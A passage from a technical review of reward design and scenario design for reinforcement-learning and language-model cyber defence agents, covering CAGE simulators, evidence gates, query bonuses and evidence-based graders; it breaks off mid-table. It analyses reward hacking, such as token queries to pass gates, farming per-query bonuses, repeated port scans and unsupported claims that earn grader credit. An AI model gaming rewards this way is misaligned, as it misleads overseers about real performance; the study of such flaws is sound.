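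The wasteful Restores have another explanation. In the individual episodes, both agents restored an enterprise server immediately after red broke into it. The exploit flag tells the agent that an intrusion has probably occurred but not what level of access red gained. Claypoole and colleagues found that successful exploits gave user-level access three or four times as often as administrator access. Assume a ratio of three to one, and assume that red gains administrator rights in its next move unless blue stops it. The average losses under the CAGE 2 reward are then:

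| Response to an exploit flag on a server | What happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Restore at once | The host is clean, at a penalty of 1 | 1 |
| Analyse, then Restore | Red gains or keeps administrator rights for one step, then blue restores | 2 |
| Remove, then Analyse, then Restore if necessary | Remove works three times in four; otherwise red keeps its rights for two steps before blue restores | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |

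The best of the three responses is to use Remove immediately and then investigate whether it worked. Restoring at once is second best, and analysing first is worst, because the delay lets red gain administrator rights. The calculation leaves out false alarms, failed actions and further spread of the attack. Under these assumptions, the agents lost points by choosing Restore over Remove, but they would have lost more by investigating before they acted.

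The Sleep attacker provides an accidental test of whether the agents used evidence. Both agents slept at nearly every step against it and never slept against the other attackers. The step count was the same in both cases, so a policy that ignored its observations would have behaved the same way against every attacker. The agents must therefore have responded to something they observed, but they needed very little information to do so. An agent that decided in the first few steps whether an attacker was present, and then followed a fixed routine, would show the same contrast.

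Faults in the simulator make any record from the original CAGE 2 somewhat uncertain. One bug hid many exploits on certain machines, so an agent that didn't respond to an exploit may have received no sign of it. Emerson and colleagues also found that several blue actions didn't work as intended, so an action in the record may have done nothing.

### Actions that CAGE 4 never carries out

In CAGE 4, a list of the actions an agent chose can differ greatly from what happened on the network. Investigating or cleaning a host keeps an agent busy for two to five steps. If the agent sends another action during those steps, the simulator discards it without an error message and records a Sleep for that step. The developers intended this behaviour. The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore an agent sends, including those it discards. The challenge's published reward tables don't include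 this deduction.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect on KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, and on H-MARL Expert, a version of the hierarchical defender described above. Both released agents check whether they are busy before they act. Rice and colleagues switched off these checks without retraining the agents and ran 100 episodes in each setting.

| Defender | Busy check | Restores sent per episode | Restores discarded | Average score |
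|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | On | 77.5 | 0 | −187.32 |
| KEEP | Off | 180.9 | 102.6 | −286.90 |
| H-MARL Expert | On | 37.2 | 0 | −136.43 |
| H-MARL Expert | Off | 183.2 | 146.0 | −282.41 |

H-MARL Expert executed the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes with the check on or off, yet its score fell by 146 points. Counting only its requests would wrongly suggest that it had restored hosts nearly five times as often.

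The same mistake can make an agent appear to investigate more than it did. Rice and colleagues cite a language-model defender built by Castro and colleagues, who grouped 499 of its actions from one episode by the reasons it gave. In one group of 101, the agent noted that it was still deploying a decoy but requested an Analyse anyway. The simulator discards any request sent while the agent is busy. A count of requests would include these as investigation, but the simulator's log would show only Sleep.

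Both counts are therefore needed. Requested actions show what the policy has learnt to choose, including habits the simulator hides, while executed actions show what the agent could have learnt from an Analyse and which hosts it disrupted. CAGE 2 doesn't have this problem because its actions finish in one step.

### Chance in a single score

Any test that compares KEEP's scores before and after a change in the evidence has to allow for chance, because KEEP picks each action at random, using probabilities assigned by its policy. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers used to generate the network but not those used to choose KEEP's actions.

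Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 starting networks. The policy's own random choices and their consequences explained 88.9% of the variation in episode scores (95% interval 71.6% to 99.8%), and differences between the starting networks explained the rest. The average scores of two identical copies of KEEP differed by as much as 14.9 points over 100 episodes, which is more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard.

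When Rice and colleagues compared identical copies episode by episode, the standard deviation of the difference in score was between 62 and 101 points. If a shuffling test lowered KEEP's score by 10 points over 100 episodes, the drop could therefore be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 80 points, a researcher would need about 250 paired episodes to narrow the 95% interval to ±10 points. The comparison of probabilities, Δ, avoids much of this noise because the agent doesn't have to play out another episode.

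Making KEEP always choose its most probable action removes the random draws, but it also changes the agent's behaviour, and its score falls from −187.32 to −552.22. A test of the evidence should therefore choose actions the same way throughout.

### The same Restores, scored against truth and against evidence

Researchers often judge how well an agent targets its containment by calculating precision, the share of containment actions that were correct. The result depends on the definition of "correct", and Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's actions using two. Under the true-state criterion, a Restore is correct if red held the host on the step before the Restore finished. Under the evidence criterion, it is correct if the host had appeared in an alert since the agent last cleaned it.

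| KEEP's action | Executed per episode | Correct by true state | Correct by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 77.1 | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| Remove | 102.6 | 24.1% | 53.9% |

Averaged over time, red held 18.9% of the hosts that blue could restore, so random choice would have hit a compromised host about that often. KEEP's Restores hit compromised hosts more than twice as often, but its Removes did little better than random choice. The true-state criterion slightly overstates the Restores' accuracy, because it also counts a Restore as correct if red took the host after KEEP had chosen to restore it.

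An alert had named the host in 71.6% of KEEP's Restores, but red held the host in only 45.6%. At least 26% of the Restores were therefore used on clean hosts that an alert had named. These mistakes were not blind actions, because KEEP had some evidence, although it was wrong or out of date.

The other 28.4% of Restores, about 22 per episode, were on hosts with no alert on record. These are the best candidates for an investigation shortcut, but KEEP could instead have inferred an intrusion from alerts on neighbouring hosts or learnt which hosts red usually attacks. The true number of Restores without an alert may be higher, because the reconstruction of alerts sometimes counts an echo of the agent's own last action as evidence.

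A rule that knows the true state doesn't score perfectly under the evidence criterion either. Rice and colleagues wrote such a rule, which orders a Restore only on compromised hosts. For each moment when KEEP used Restore, they worked out which host the rule would have chosen. An alert had named that host in only 70.1% of cases, slightly below KEEP's 71.6%. In the remaining cases, the host was compromised but the simulator had given no alert about it.

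The rule also shows that a high true-state precision doesn't guarantee a good score. Rice and colleagues let it override KEEP whenever one of KEEP's agents was responsible for a compromised host. The combination got 65.2% of its Restores right, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone. The 65.2% understates the rule's accuracy, because KEEP still chose about a third of the combination's Restores, in cases where the rule found nothing to restore.

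Despite its better targeting, the combination scored about 333 points worse than KEEP. It sent roughly 402 orders per episode, and the simulator deducted a point for each order but carried out only about 74. Rice and colleagues then made the rule wait until an agent was free. The combination executed exactly the same actions, so its precision stayed at 65.2%, but it now scored only 5.5 points below KEEP, a gap small enough to be chance. Its precision also isn't evidence of investigation, because the rule read the answer directly from the simulator.

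Published precision figures for KEEP vary for similar reasons. Rice and colleagues note that the paper on a competing agent, ACDZero, reports 61% precision for KEEP without defining a correct action. That figure lies between the two in the table, so readers can't tell which criterion the paper used. KEEP's precision is 33.3% when Restores and Removes are pooled and scored against the true state. H-MARL Expert gets 75.4% on its developers' version of that measure, which is stricter about Removes.

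### False alarms and evidence that arrives free

If an agent's record in CAGE 4 contains hundreds of Restore and Remove actions but no Analyse actions, the agent could still have based each action on one of Monitor's automatic alerts. But it did not use Analyse to check those alerts before acting, which matters when many of them are false.

Alerts in CAGE 4 are weak evidence that a host is compromised. Rice and colleagues listed the hosts that had appeared in an alert since their last cleaning, using episodes in which their rule supervised KEEP. Against the standard attacker, 38.0% of hosts were on the list at any given time, and the attacker held 28.5% of those. The list included only about half of the compromised hosts. Some alerts came from green agents doing ordinary work, and old alerts stayed on the list until the host was cleaned.

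KEEP's Restores were right 45.6% of the time, better than picking at random from this list, so it must have used more than the fact that an alert had once named the host. It might have responded to recent or repeated alerts, which would be a sensible use of evidence available without investigating. It might also have learnt where red tends to go, which would be closer to a shortcut. The shuffling test could separate these explanations, because shuffling would remove the benefit of alerts but not the benefit of having learnt where red tends to go.

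More than half of KEEP's Restores, about 42 per episode, were on clean hosts. At one point each, they account for about 42 of the 187 points it lost, not counting any penalty for interrupting users. An accurate Analyse might have prevented many of these Restores, but each Analyse would also have occupied the agent for two steps while red kept moving. The audit doesn't measure which effect is larger.

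Green agents cause false alarms, which a researcher can use to learn what an agent that never analyses is responding to. The full record shows whether red or green caused each alert, which the agent can't see. The researcher compares how often the agent contains a host after a red alert, after a green alert, and with no alert. If the three rates are equal, the agent is ignoring alerts. If it responds equally often to red and green alerts but rarely acts without one, it is using the evidence it gets without analysing and could benefit from checking. If it responds more often to red alerts than to green, it already has some way to tell them apart, such as their timing or the activity on nearby hosts, and an Analyse would add less.

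## Rewards and action rules that make evidence count

An agent may skip investigation because skipping earns more reward, or because training never found a better policy. Four of the five remedies below address the first problem by changing which behaviour earns the most. They penalise wrong containment, block containment without evidence, reward evidence, or score the steps of an investigation. The fifth, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged and can only help training find it.

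### A price on wrong containment

The one-host model assumed that a look is always accurate. When looks are sometimes wrong, the penalty f for isolating a clean host can be too large as well as too small. Suppose a look flags nine in ten compromised hosts, but also one in ten clean ones. If the agent isolates only flagged hosts, looking first earns:

0.9p(1 − h) − c − 0.1(1 − p)f

With the earlier values of 0.1 for the delay risk h and the cost c, the best choice depends on f as follows.

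| Probability p that the host is compromised | Isolate at once | Look first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | f below 0.59 | f from 0.59 to 9.65 | f above 9.65 |
| 0.3 | f below 0.25 | f from 0.25 to 2.04 | f above 2.04 |
| 0.2 | f below 0.19 | f from 0.19 to 0.78 | f above 0.78 |

Above the upper limit, the agent loses more reward by investigating and wrongly flagging hosts than it gains by stopping attacks. At f = 5, it would investigate the strongest of these alerts and ignore the other two. OpenSec's reward has no extra penalty for letting an attack finish, and adding one would raise the upper limit.

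In *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026) tested four reward schemes on an agent that works alongside Splunk, a platform for collecting and searching security logs. For each five-minute window of network traffic, the agent either contains the traffic or allows it. The researchers used simulated traffic containing port scans and floods, and part of a public Splunk dataset called Boss of the SOC. In the table, recall is the share of malicious windows that the agent contained.

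| Reward scheme | Precision, simulated | Recall, simulated | Precision, public | Recall, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A: missed attacks lose more than false positives | 0.636 | 0.998 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Mode B: false positives lose more than missed attacks | 0.976 | 0.495 | about 0.85 | 0.873 |
| Mode C: intermediate penalties for both | 0.645 | 0.998 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| Mode D: similar to C, with random noise added | 0.926 | 0.696 | about 0.82 | about 0.82 |

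For every 100 malicious windows in the simulated data, the Mode A agent contained nearly all, along with roughly 57 harmless ones. The Mode B agent contained about one harmless window but let about 50 malicious ones through. It had no way to investigate, so when the evidence was doubtful, it could avoid containing harmless windows only by doing nothing.

The higher penalty for false positives probably contributed to this inaction, but the study can't isolate its effect. Mode B also gave a substantial reward for correctly allowing harmless traffic, and Sahay and colleagues don't publish the size of any penalty. Modes C and D differed mainly in the added noise, yet their simulated results differed widely, so chance in training may matter as much as the penalty. On the public data, Mode B had the highest recall of the four.

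### A rule that blocks containment until the agent has evidence

An evidence gate stops an agent from containing a host until it has fetched evidence about that host. A simulator can enforce this rule with action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. A ship simulator in the next section also uses action masking.

The agent can satisfy the gate with a token query, fetching one log entry about the host and then isolating the host whatever the entry shows. The table gives the average reward at p = 0.6, using the imperfect look described above.

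| Behaviour | No penalty (f = 0) | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once, which the gate forbids | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Query, then isolate regardless | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Query, then isolate only if flagged | 0.386 | 0.366 |

Without a penalty, the best policy the gate allows is to make a token query. This uses up time and a query without making the agent's decision any better informed.

The gate works much better when combined with a modest penalty. The query reduces the agent's reward whether or not the agent uses the result, so using it becomes the best choice once f exceeds 0.15, compared with 0.59 without the gate. The gate also makes the result easier to learn from, because an untrained agent can no longer drop the query, and its average reward rises each time it uses the result correctly.

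The gate lowers the agent's reward when the evidence is already clear. At p = 0.95 and f = 0.5, isolating at once earns 0.925. With the gate, the agent's best option is to make a token query and then isolate, which earns 0.73. A well-designed gate would therefore accept evidence the agent did not request, such as a decoy alert in CAGE 4.

There is little evidence about how well gates work. SENTINEL-RL has a gate, but its developers didn't test the agent without it. OpenSec has no gate, but its results show that fetching evidence doesn't guarantee correct decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually fetched trusted evidence before containing a target, yet it still made a mistake in most episodes.

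A stricter gate checks whether the evidence supports the agent's verdict. In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) built a team of language models that investigates alerts about distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic. One model, the Triage Agent, asks questions and then gives a verdict. Another, the Critique Agent, rejects the verdict if the evidence doesn't justify it, and the investigation continues. An accurate critic should reject a verdict based only on a token query. However, every version the researchers compared used the same critic, and they don't report how often it rejected a verdict, so its contribution is unknown.

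### Payment for each piece of evidence

A designer can also pay the agent a bonus b for every query. If wrong containment carries no penalty, the agent will isolate the host in the end whatever it finds. With n queries beforehand, it earns on average:

p(1 − h)ⁿ + n(b − c)

One more query adds:

b − c − ph(1 − h)ⁿ

The last term shrinks as n grows, because the attack has probably finished and there is less left to lose. So if the first query increases the agent's reward, each later one increases it by more. With the usual values, the first query does so for any bonus above 0.16. At b = 0.2, an agent that queries for 14 steps and isolates at the fifteenth earns about 1.54, while one that isolates at once earns 0.60. By the time the first agent isolates, an attacker on the host would have had a 77% chance of finishing.

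Training produced this kind of behaviour in an attacking agent in a 2026 student project at Stanford University. The students trained a language model to break into a small test network and initially gave it a bonus for each valid command. The attacker learnt to repeat port scans, which were safe and earned a small reward each time. The students reduced the bonus and penalised repeated scans. A one-time bonus for leaking credentials then led the attacker to collect the credentials and stop. The attacker went on to gain administrator rights only after the students removed that bonus.

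The project isn't peer-reviewed, and each configuration ran only once. It also concerns an attacker, so applying its findings to defenders is an inference. Still, the second trap is a useful warning for designers who plan to reward only the first query about each host. That limit stops repeated queries, but an agent may still collect the bonus without using what it found.

Zloof and colleagues provide direct evidence from a defensive task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as the Triage Agent, using a reward that combined a score for the content of each step with a bonus of 0.2 for asking a question. They then trained it with only one of these two parts. All the trained versions also received a small bonus for correct formatting. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

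| Reward | Average steps | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.97 | 0.455 | 0.159 | 0.236 |
| Question bonus only | 4.47 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.308 |
| Content score only | 3.10 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.769 |
| Both | 3.70 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.869 |

The question bonus alone more than doubled the length of the investigations, but the agent still wrongly flagged about 70% of the harmless alerts and did worse than a rule that flags every alert, which has an F1 of 0.444. When the agent also earned a score for content, the same bonus raised precision from 0.686 to 0.876 and barely changed recall. A bonus for continuing an investigation seems to help only if something else in the reward makes the agent's questions worth asking.

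### Scoring each step against a ranked checklist

The content score in I2C-GRPO comes from a ranked checklist of findings, which Zloof and colleagues prepared before training for each of 1,536 points in past investigations. They made each checklist in three steps:

1. Three leading language models proposed what to investigate next.
2. Another model broke the proposals down into separate findings, such as traffic on an unusual port or contact with a compromised host.
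3. A panel of three models ranked the findings by importance.

If the checklist has K findings, the one in position k has weight w(k) = K + 1 − k. During training, another language model decides which findings a proposed step addresses. The score is then:

(sum of w(k)² over the findings addressed) / (sum of w(k)² over the whole checklist)

Squaring the weights favours the most important findings over broad coverage. Zloof and colleagues give an example with four findings, whose squared weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1. A step that addresses the first and third scores 20/30, or about 0.67. A step that addresses the second, third and fourth scores 14/30, or about 0.47, although it covers more findings.

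In training, the agent suggests eight possible next steps from the same point, and GRPO compares their scores without any of the steps being carried out. This takes much less computation than completing every investigation, and it gives the agent feedback on each question. But the agent never sees what its question would have uncovered, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the final verdict is correct.

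The researchers trained the agent on alerts from a staged attack recorded in 2000 and tested it on 1,400 alerts from a dataset recorded in 2018. It wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless alerts, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini in the same role. The ranking seems to matter, since F1 fell from 0.869 to 0.810 with equal weights and to 0.749 with the ranking reversed.

Some of this success may not come from investigation. Each alert includes the name of the detection rule that triggered it, and Zloof and colleagues didn't test how well that name alone would separate attacks from harmless traffic. The agent also judges past alerts and takes no action to contain attacks, so an attack can't progress while the agent asks questions.

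The matching model reads the agent's reasoning as well as its question, so the agent can skip investigation and still earn credit for stating a finding that no evidence yet supports. If the checklist includes "an attacker has already compromised this host", asserting this may earn as much credit as asking whether it is true. The reward has no penalty for extra or unsupported claims, so an agent could raise its score by making more claims. Zloof and colleagues didn't monitor whether this happened. A penalty for unsupported claims would address the problem.

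### Paying only for conclusions that rest on evidence

An alternative is to score the conclusion and the evidence together, as *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) does for language models that diagnose faults in databases. These faults are errors in data or software, such as an outdated exchange rate that makes a revenue figure wrong, so there is no intruder to contain.

The researchers introduce most faults themselves, which means they know the cause and the records that lead to it. They measure how much of that evidence the agent opened:

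evidence recall = (required records the agent opened) / (all required records)

The exchange-rate example has three required records. An agent that opens all three before naming the cause has an evidence recall of 1. An agent that opens only one and guesses correctly has a recall of 1/3. Any correct answer with a recall below 1/2 counts as a lucky guess.

Kwok and colleagues formalise this grader as a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which required events have happened. The reward for an action depends on the automaton's state. For the exchange-rate fault, the machine could advance one state each time the agent opens a required record. A correct answer would then earn the full reward only after the agent had opened at least two of the three records.

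In network defence, a designer could give each host its own reward machine, which would reward the agent for isolating a compromised host only if the agent had already fetched evidence about it. In the invented OpenSec episode, isolating host C would have earned nothing, because the model had no evidence about it. Unlike a gate, this still lets the agent act immediately in an emergency, but the agent earns no reward for doing so.

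Kwok and colleagues present the reward machine only as a formal description of the grader. They also used the evidence score in training, through a simpler arrangement in which GRPO takes evidence recall into account when an answer is correct.

Suppose, for example, that a correct answer earns its evidence recall as a reward and a wrong answer earns zero. If four attempts earn 1, 1/3, 0 and 0, the average is 1/3. The well-supported answer then gets an advantage of about +1.63, the lucky guess that earned 1/3 gets 0, and the two wrong answers get about −0.82 each. A reward for correctness alone would have reinforced the guess too.

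On about 500 held-out tasks, this training raised the share of correct diagnoses from 29.2% to 36.7%. The share of correct diagnoses that lacked enough evidence fell from 16.3% to 5.4%. The results for supervised training on reference investigations look much worse, but they are inconsistent, because lucky guesses (correct diagnoses without enough evidence) make up 20.0% of all answers, while only 17.1% of answers are correct.

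A separate training method, which repeatedly generated tasks that exposed unsupported answers, transferred less well. On the main set of test tasks, it raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 58.6% to 60.6% but barely changed the share of unsupported answers, which fell from 13.3% to 13.0%.

Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the grader can't detect whether the agent used the evidence. An agent could open every required record, ignore them all and guess. Evidence recall alone also favours opening as many records as possible. Kwok and colleagues also measure evidence precision, the share of opened records that were relevant, which falls when an agent opens everything.

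A grader can make the opposite error when the agent already has a good clue. In one group of faults, the error message named the renamed column that had caused the failure. GPT-5 gave the right cause every time, but the grader classed 92% of its answers as lucky guesses. An agent trained to avoid that label would look up records it might not need. A network defender could learn the same habit if its reward did not count alerts that arrive without a request as evidence.

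### Why potential-based shaping can't remove an optimal shortcut

The remedies so far change how much complete policies earn. Potential-based shaping gives the agent extra feedback along the way without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds this amount to its reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

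Over two steps, the additions come to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

Over an episode of T steps, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

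To encourage investigation, a designer could set the potential Φ to 0.3 once the agent has fetched evidence about the alerted host, and to 0 before that and at the end of the episode. With γ = 1, the agent gains 0.3 when it fetches the evidence and loses 0.3 when the episode ends. These cancel, so in the original one-host model with f = 0, investigating first still earns 0.44 and isolating the host immediately still earns 0.60. Isolating immediately remains optimal however large the potential is.

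The shaping can help when looking is the better policy but the agent hasn't learned it yet. Early in training, an algorithm's estimates of future rewards don't yet include the later loss of 0.3, so the immediate gain makes the agent more likely to look. As the estimates improve, this effect fades, and the agent keeps looking only if the information is worth more than the reward lost by looking.

The added reward does not help GRPO when it compares only the total rewards of complete attempts, because every attempt from the same starting point receives the same addition, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

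The guarantee also depends on the potential at the end of the episode. CAGE 2 stops after a fixed number of steps, often in the middle of an attack. If the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero, the agent can gain reward by finishing in a high-potential state, whether or not the network is safer.

### Shaping from a language model's advice

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) compared potential-based shaping with bonuses based on a language model's advice. They trained agents on CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. At intervals during training, they gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite descriptions of recent situations in which an attack had spread to a new host and asked it what to do. In CAGE 2, it could recommend Analyse, Remove or Restore. The finished agent runs without the language model.

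The agent earns a bonus of 0.01 when its action matches the language model's advice for a newly compromised host. Among actions that don't match, Restore earns 50% of the bonus, Remove 30% and Analyse 15%. Before any advice arrives, Restore and Remove earn small bonuses and Analyse earns none. If the advice leaves out a host to which the attack has just spread, Restore earns the full bonus there. The scheme therefore rewards containment more than investigation unless the language model recommends Analyse.

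The timing of the bonus may also encourage agents to act before they have evidence. In the published algorithm, the agent chooses an action, the simulator carries out the step, and the training program then identifies newly compromised hosts and adds the bonus to the action from that same step. An agent can therefore earn the bonus by restoring a host before seeing any sign of the new compromise. Against an attacker with a fixed timetable, the bonus would reward a correct prediction.

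These bonuses don't cancel over an episode, and Martinez and colleagues don't claim that they preserve the best policy. But they add up to at most one point over 100 steps, so the best policy under the altered reward can score at most one point below the best possible score under the original. This limit holds only if the training program adds the bonuses before any rescaling of the reward. A one-point difference could still determine whether an agent chooses an unnecessary Restore or a check.

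The table gives average scores after 300,000 training steps. For potential-based shaping, it shows the best of three strengths that the researchers tried.

| Setting | Standard PPO | Potential-based shaping | Ask the Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

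Ask the Expert did best in all four settings, while potential-based shaping did worse than standard PPO in three. This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the best possible policy and not how quickly an agent learns it. The training was also much shorter than the MiniCAGE runs in which some agents were still improving at the end.

The choice of potential may have made learning harder. Martinez and colleagues used the negative of the visible threat, so the potential falls when the agent sees more signs of compromise. If Analyse uncovers an intruder, the agent immediately loses reward and recovers it only after cleaning the host. A potential that rises as the agent gathers evidence would give the opposite signal, but they didn't test one. They also report only scores, not how often the agents used Analyse, so it is unclear whether either kind of shaping led to more investigation.

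## Scenarios in which acting blind fails

Rewards and action rules change what an agent earns by investigating, but they don't make what it will find uncertain. To make investigation worthwhile, a designer also has to change the scenario so that an agent that has memorised past episodes still doesn't know what is happening in the current one.

### Two hosts, one alert

Suppose two hosts raise the same alert, and the attacker controls exactly one of them, with equal probability for each. Stopping the attack earns 1. Isolating either host costs 0.5 in lost service, whether or not it is compromised. A look costs 0.1 and is always accurate. The defender's options earn, on average:

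- Isolate both hosts: 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0
- Isolate one at random: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0
- Look at one host, then isolate the compromised one: 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

One look is enough, because if the first host is clean, the other must be compromised. Doing nothing also earns 0.

If the attacker always enters through host A, isolating A at once earns 0.5, while looking first still earns 0.4. If A is instead the compromised host with probability q, isolating it at once earns q − 0.5, so looking first is better only when q is below 0.9. Acting blind would therefore still be the better policy against an attacker that chose A 19 times in 20.

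The lost service matters as much as the uncertainty. If isolation were free, isolating both hosts would earn 1 and looking first only 0.9.

Episodes without an attack can make looking first worthwhile again, even when the entry host never changes. Suppose half the episodes contain no attack, but the hosts raise the alert anyway. Isolating A at once now earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while looking at A first earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15. If the entry host also varies, finding one host clean does not show whether the other is compromised. The best policy is then to look at one host, and at the other if the first is clean, which earns 0.075.

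| Scenario | Best result from isolating at once | Do nothing | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker always enters through A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Attacker enters through either host | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Either host, but isolation is free | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always A, attack in half the episodes | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Either host, attack in half the episodes | −0.25 | 0 | 0.075 |

### The cue each change removes

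| Scenario change | Cue it removes or cost it adds |
|---|---|
| Varied entry points | Removes the known starting host |
| Varied attack orders | Removes the known route, which shows which hosts must still be clean |
| Random timing | Removes the step count as a guide to the attacker's progress |
| Episodes without an attack | Removes the certainty that some host needs containing |
| Benign users | Adds lost service to every wrong isolation |
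| False alerts | Removes the certainty that a host with an alert is compromised |
| Missed or delayed alerts | Removes the certainty that a host without an alert is clean |
| Compromise hidden until someone looks | Removes the free answer in the observation |

The last row follows the same arithmetic as the fixed entry host. If the observation names the compromised host, the defender can isolate it immediately for a penalty of 0.5, and looking first wastes 0.1. Most of these changes only remove a cue. Unless the scenario includes benign users or otherwise penalises disruption, isolating every host can still be the best policy for a defender with no cues left.

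### Attacks that start at a random time

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) studies a defender that can stop an intruder only by blocking the network's gateway, which also cuts off every client. At each step the defender either continues or blocks the gateway, and blocking ends the episode. Until the intrusion begins, it has a 0.2 probability of starting at each step. The attacker then follows a fixed script. The defender sees running counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. Hammar and Stadler based these counts on measurements from an emulated network where ordinary clients also generate traffic.

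| Defender's choice | No intrusion yet | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +10 | −90 |
| Block the gateway | −100 | +100 |

A blind policy can only choose when to block, and with these rewards the best choice is the third step. The first two steps earn 10 and −10 on average, which cancel out. By the third step the intrusion has begun with probability 0.36, so blocking earns 36 − 64 = −28 on average, and the total is also −28. A defender that knew when the intrusion began would earn 150 on average. Because the intrusion starts at a random time, only evidence can close this large gap.

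Hammar and Stadler trained one defender against a noisy attacker and another against a stealthy one, and compared them with two simple rules. One rule always blocked at step 6 and acted too early in 50% of episodes, although the stated start probability implies a rate of about a third. The other blocked at the first alert and acted too early in 80%. The trained defenders did far better than both rules and came close to the result possible when the start time is known. They usually blocked once the total number of alerts passed about 130, even though their input also included the step count. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), trained defenders again did significantly better than a rule that blocks at any alert.

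These defenders used evidence but didn't have to fetch it, because the alert counts arrived at every step. The closest they came to investigating was choosing to continue, which gave them another step of evidence but risked losing 90 points. Because the stealthy attacker set off fewer alerts, the defender trained against it had weaker evidence and blocked too early more often.

### Variation has to reach the training run

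CAGE 4 varies where attacks appear. According to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), red starts on a random machine in a contractor's network, and new red agents can appear elsewhere when a green agent opens a phishing email or uses a compromised service. A defender that has just cleaned its own area can't predict which host will be compromised next. However, red always keeps a foothold in the contractor's network, so the defender can still assume that every episode contains an attack.

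Other researchers have varied the connections between hosts, the number of hosts and the attacker's target. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) reviews this work and cites a study by Wolk and colleagues in which defenders did significantly worse on network layouts they hadn't seen in training. Like the tests across attackers, this result doesn't show whether the defenders had stopped looking for evidence.

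A simulator can offer varied layouts that the agent never encounters. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's published training program starts every episode from the same layout, although CAGE 4 generates many. They couldn't tell whether the released KEEP agent came from that program. They then trained two new agents from the same random seed, one on a single layout and one with a new layout at each update (every five episodes), and scored both on the same 100 test episodes.

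| Updates | Single layout | Fresh layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −458 | −483 |
| 800 | −306 | −336 |
| 1,200 | −353 | −371 |
| 1,600 | −312 | −360 |
| 2,000 (average of four evaluations) | −387 | −317 |

The agent trained on one layout led at the first four checkpoints but finished 70 points behind. It may have learned that network quickly and then gained little from further practice. But each agent's score moved by tens of points between checkpoints, and there was only one run of each kind, so the result is weak evidence that training on varied layouts helps.

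The variation also has to be hard to predict, unlike Yawning Titan's alternating order of play or CAGE 2's choice between two active attackers.

### Quiet episodes and users who lose service

In CAGE 2 episodes without an attack, an agent can use Remove on clean machines at every step and still get a perfect score because, as Claypoole and colleagues note, only Restore carries its own penalty. These episodes test judgement better if every disruptive action carries a penalty and the network produces some alerts that look like an attack. Without these alerts, the agent can infer from the lack of any alerts that it doesn't need to act.

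CAGE 4 has no quiet episodes, but its green agents create both of those conditions, because they set off false alerts and blue loses points when green agents can't work. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), green agents also have a small chance of letting red in through phishing. Blue therefore can't learn to ignore everything green agents do, because the next incident may begin with one of them.

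In the two-host example with a fixed entry host, looking first is the best choice only when between 20% and 80% of episodes contain an attack. If attacks are more frequent, the defender should isolate host A immediately, and if they are rarer, it should ignore the alert.

### False and late alerts on a simulated ship

*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) tested defenders that received unreliable alerts. Its simulator, IPMSRL, represents part of the system that controls a ship's machinery, including propulsion and chilled water. At each step the defender either waits or picks a node and contains it, eradicates its infection or recovers it. An episode ends when the defender has removed every infection, when the attacker has compromised all the critical nodes, or after 50 steps.

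The simulator has three levels of difficulty:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alert, per node and step | 0 | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of detecting an infected node, per step | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Delay for alerts from the earliest attack stages | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Delay for alerts from the middle stages | 0 steps | 0 steps | 1 step |
| Chance that a defensive action works | 100% | 90% | 75% |

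At the hard level, a node that stays clean for 50 steps has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alert. A defender that contains every node with an alert will therefore disrupt many clean nodes.

Wilson and colleagues trained defenders with PPO for 2.5 million steps, using four random seeds. They tried two training aids. A curriculum raised the difficulty from easy to medium to hard during training. Action masking removed options that a security expert considered pointless or impossible, such as containing a node that had no alert. They also wrote a set of fixed rules for comparison. The table gives the average reward per episode.

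| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
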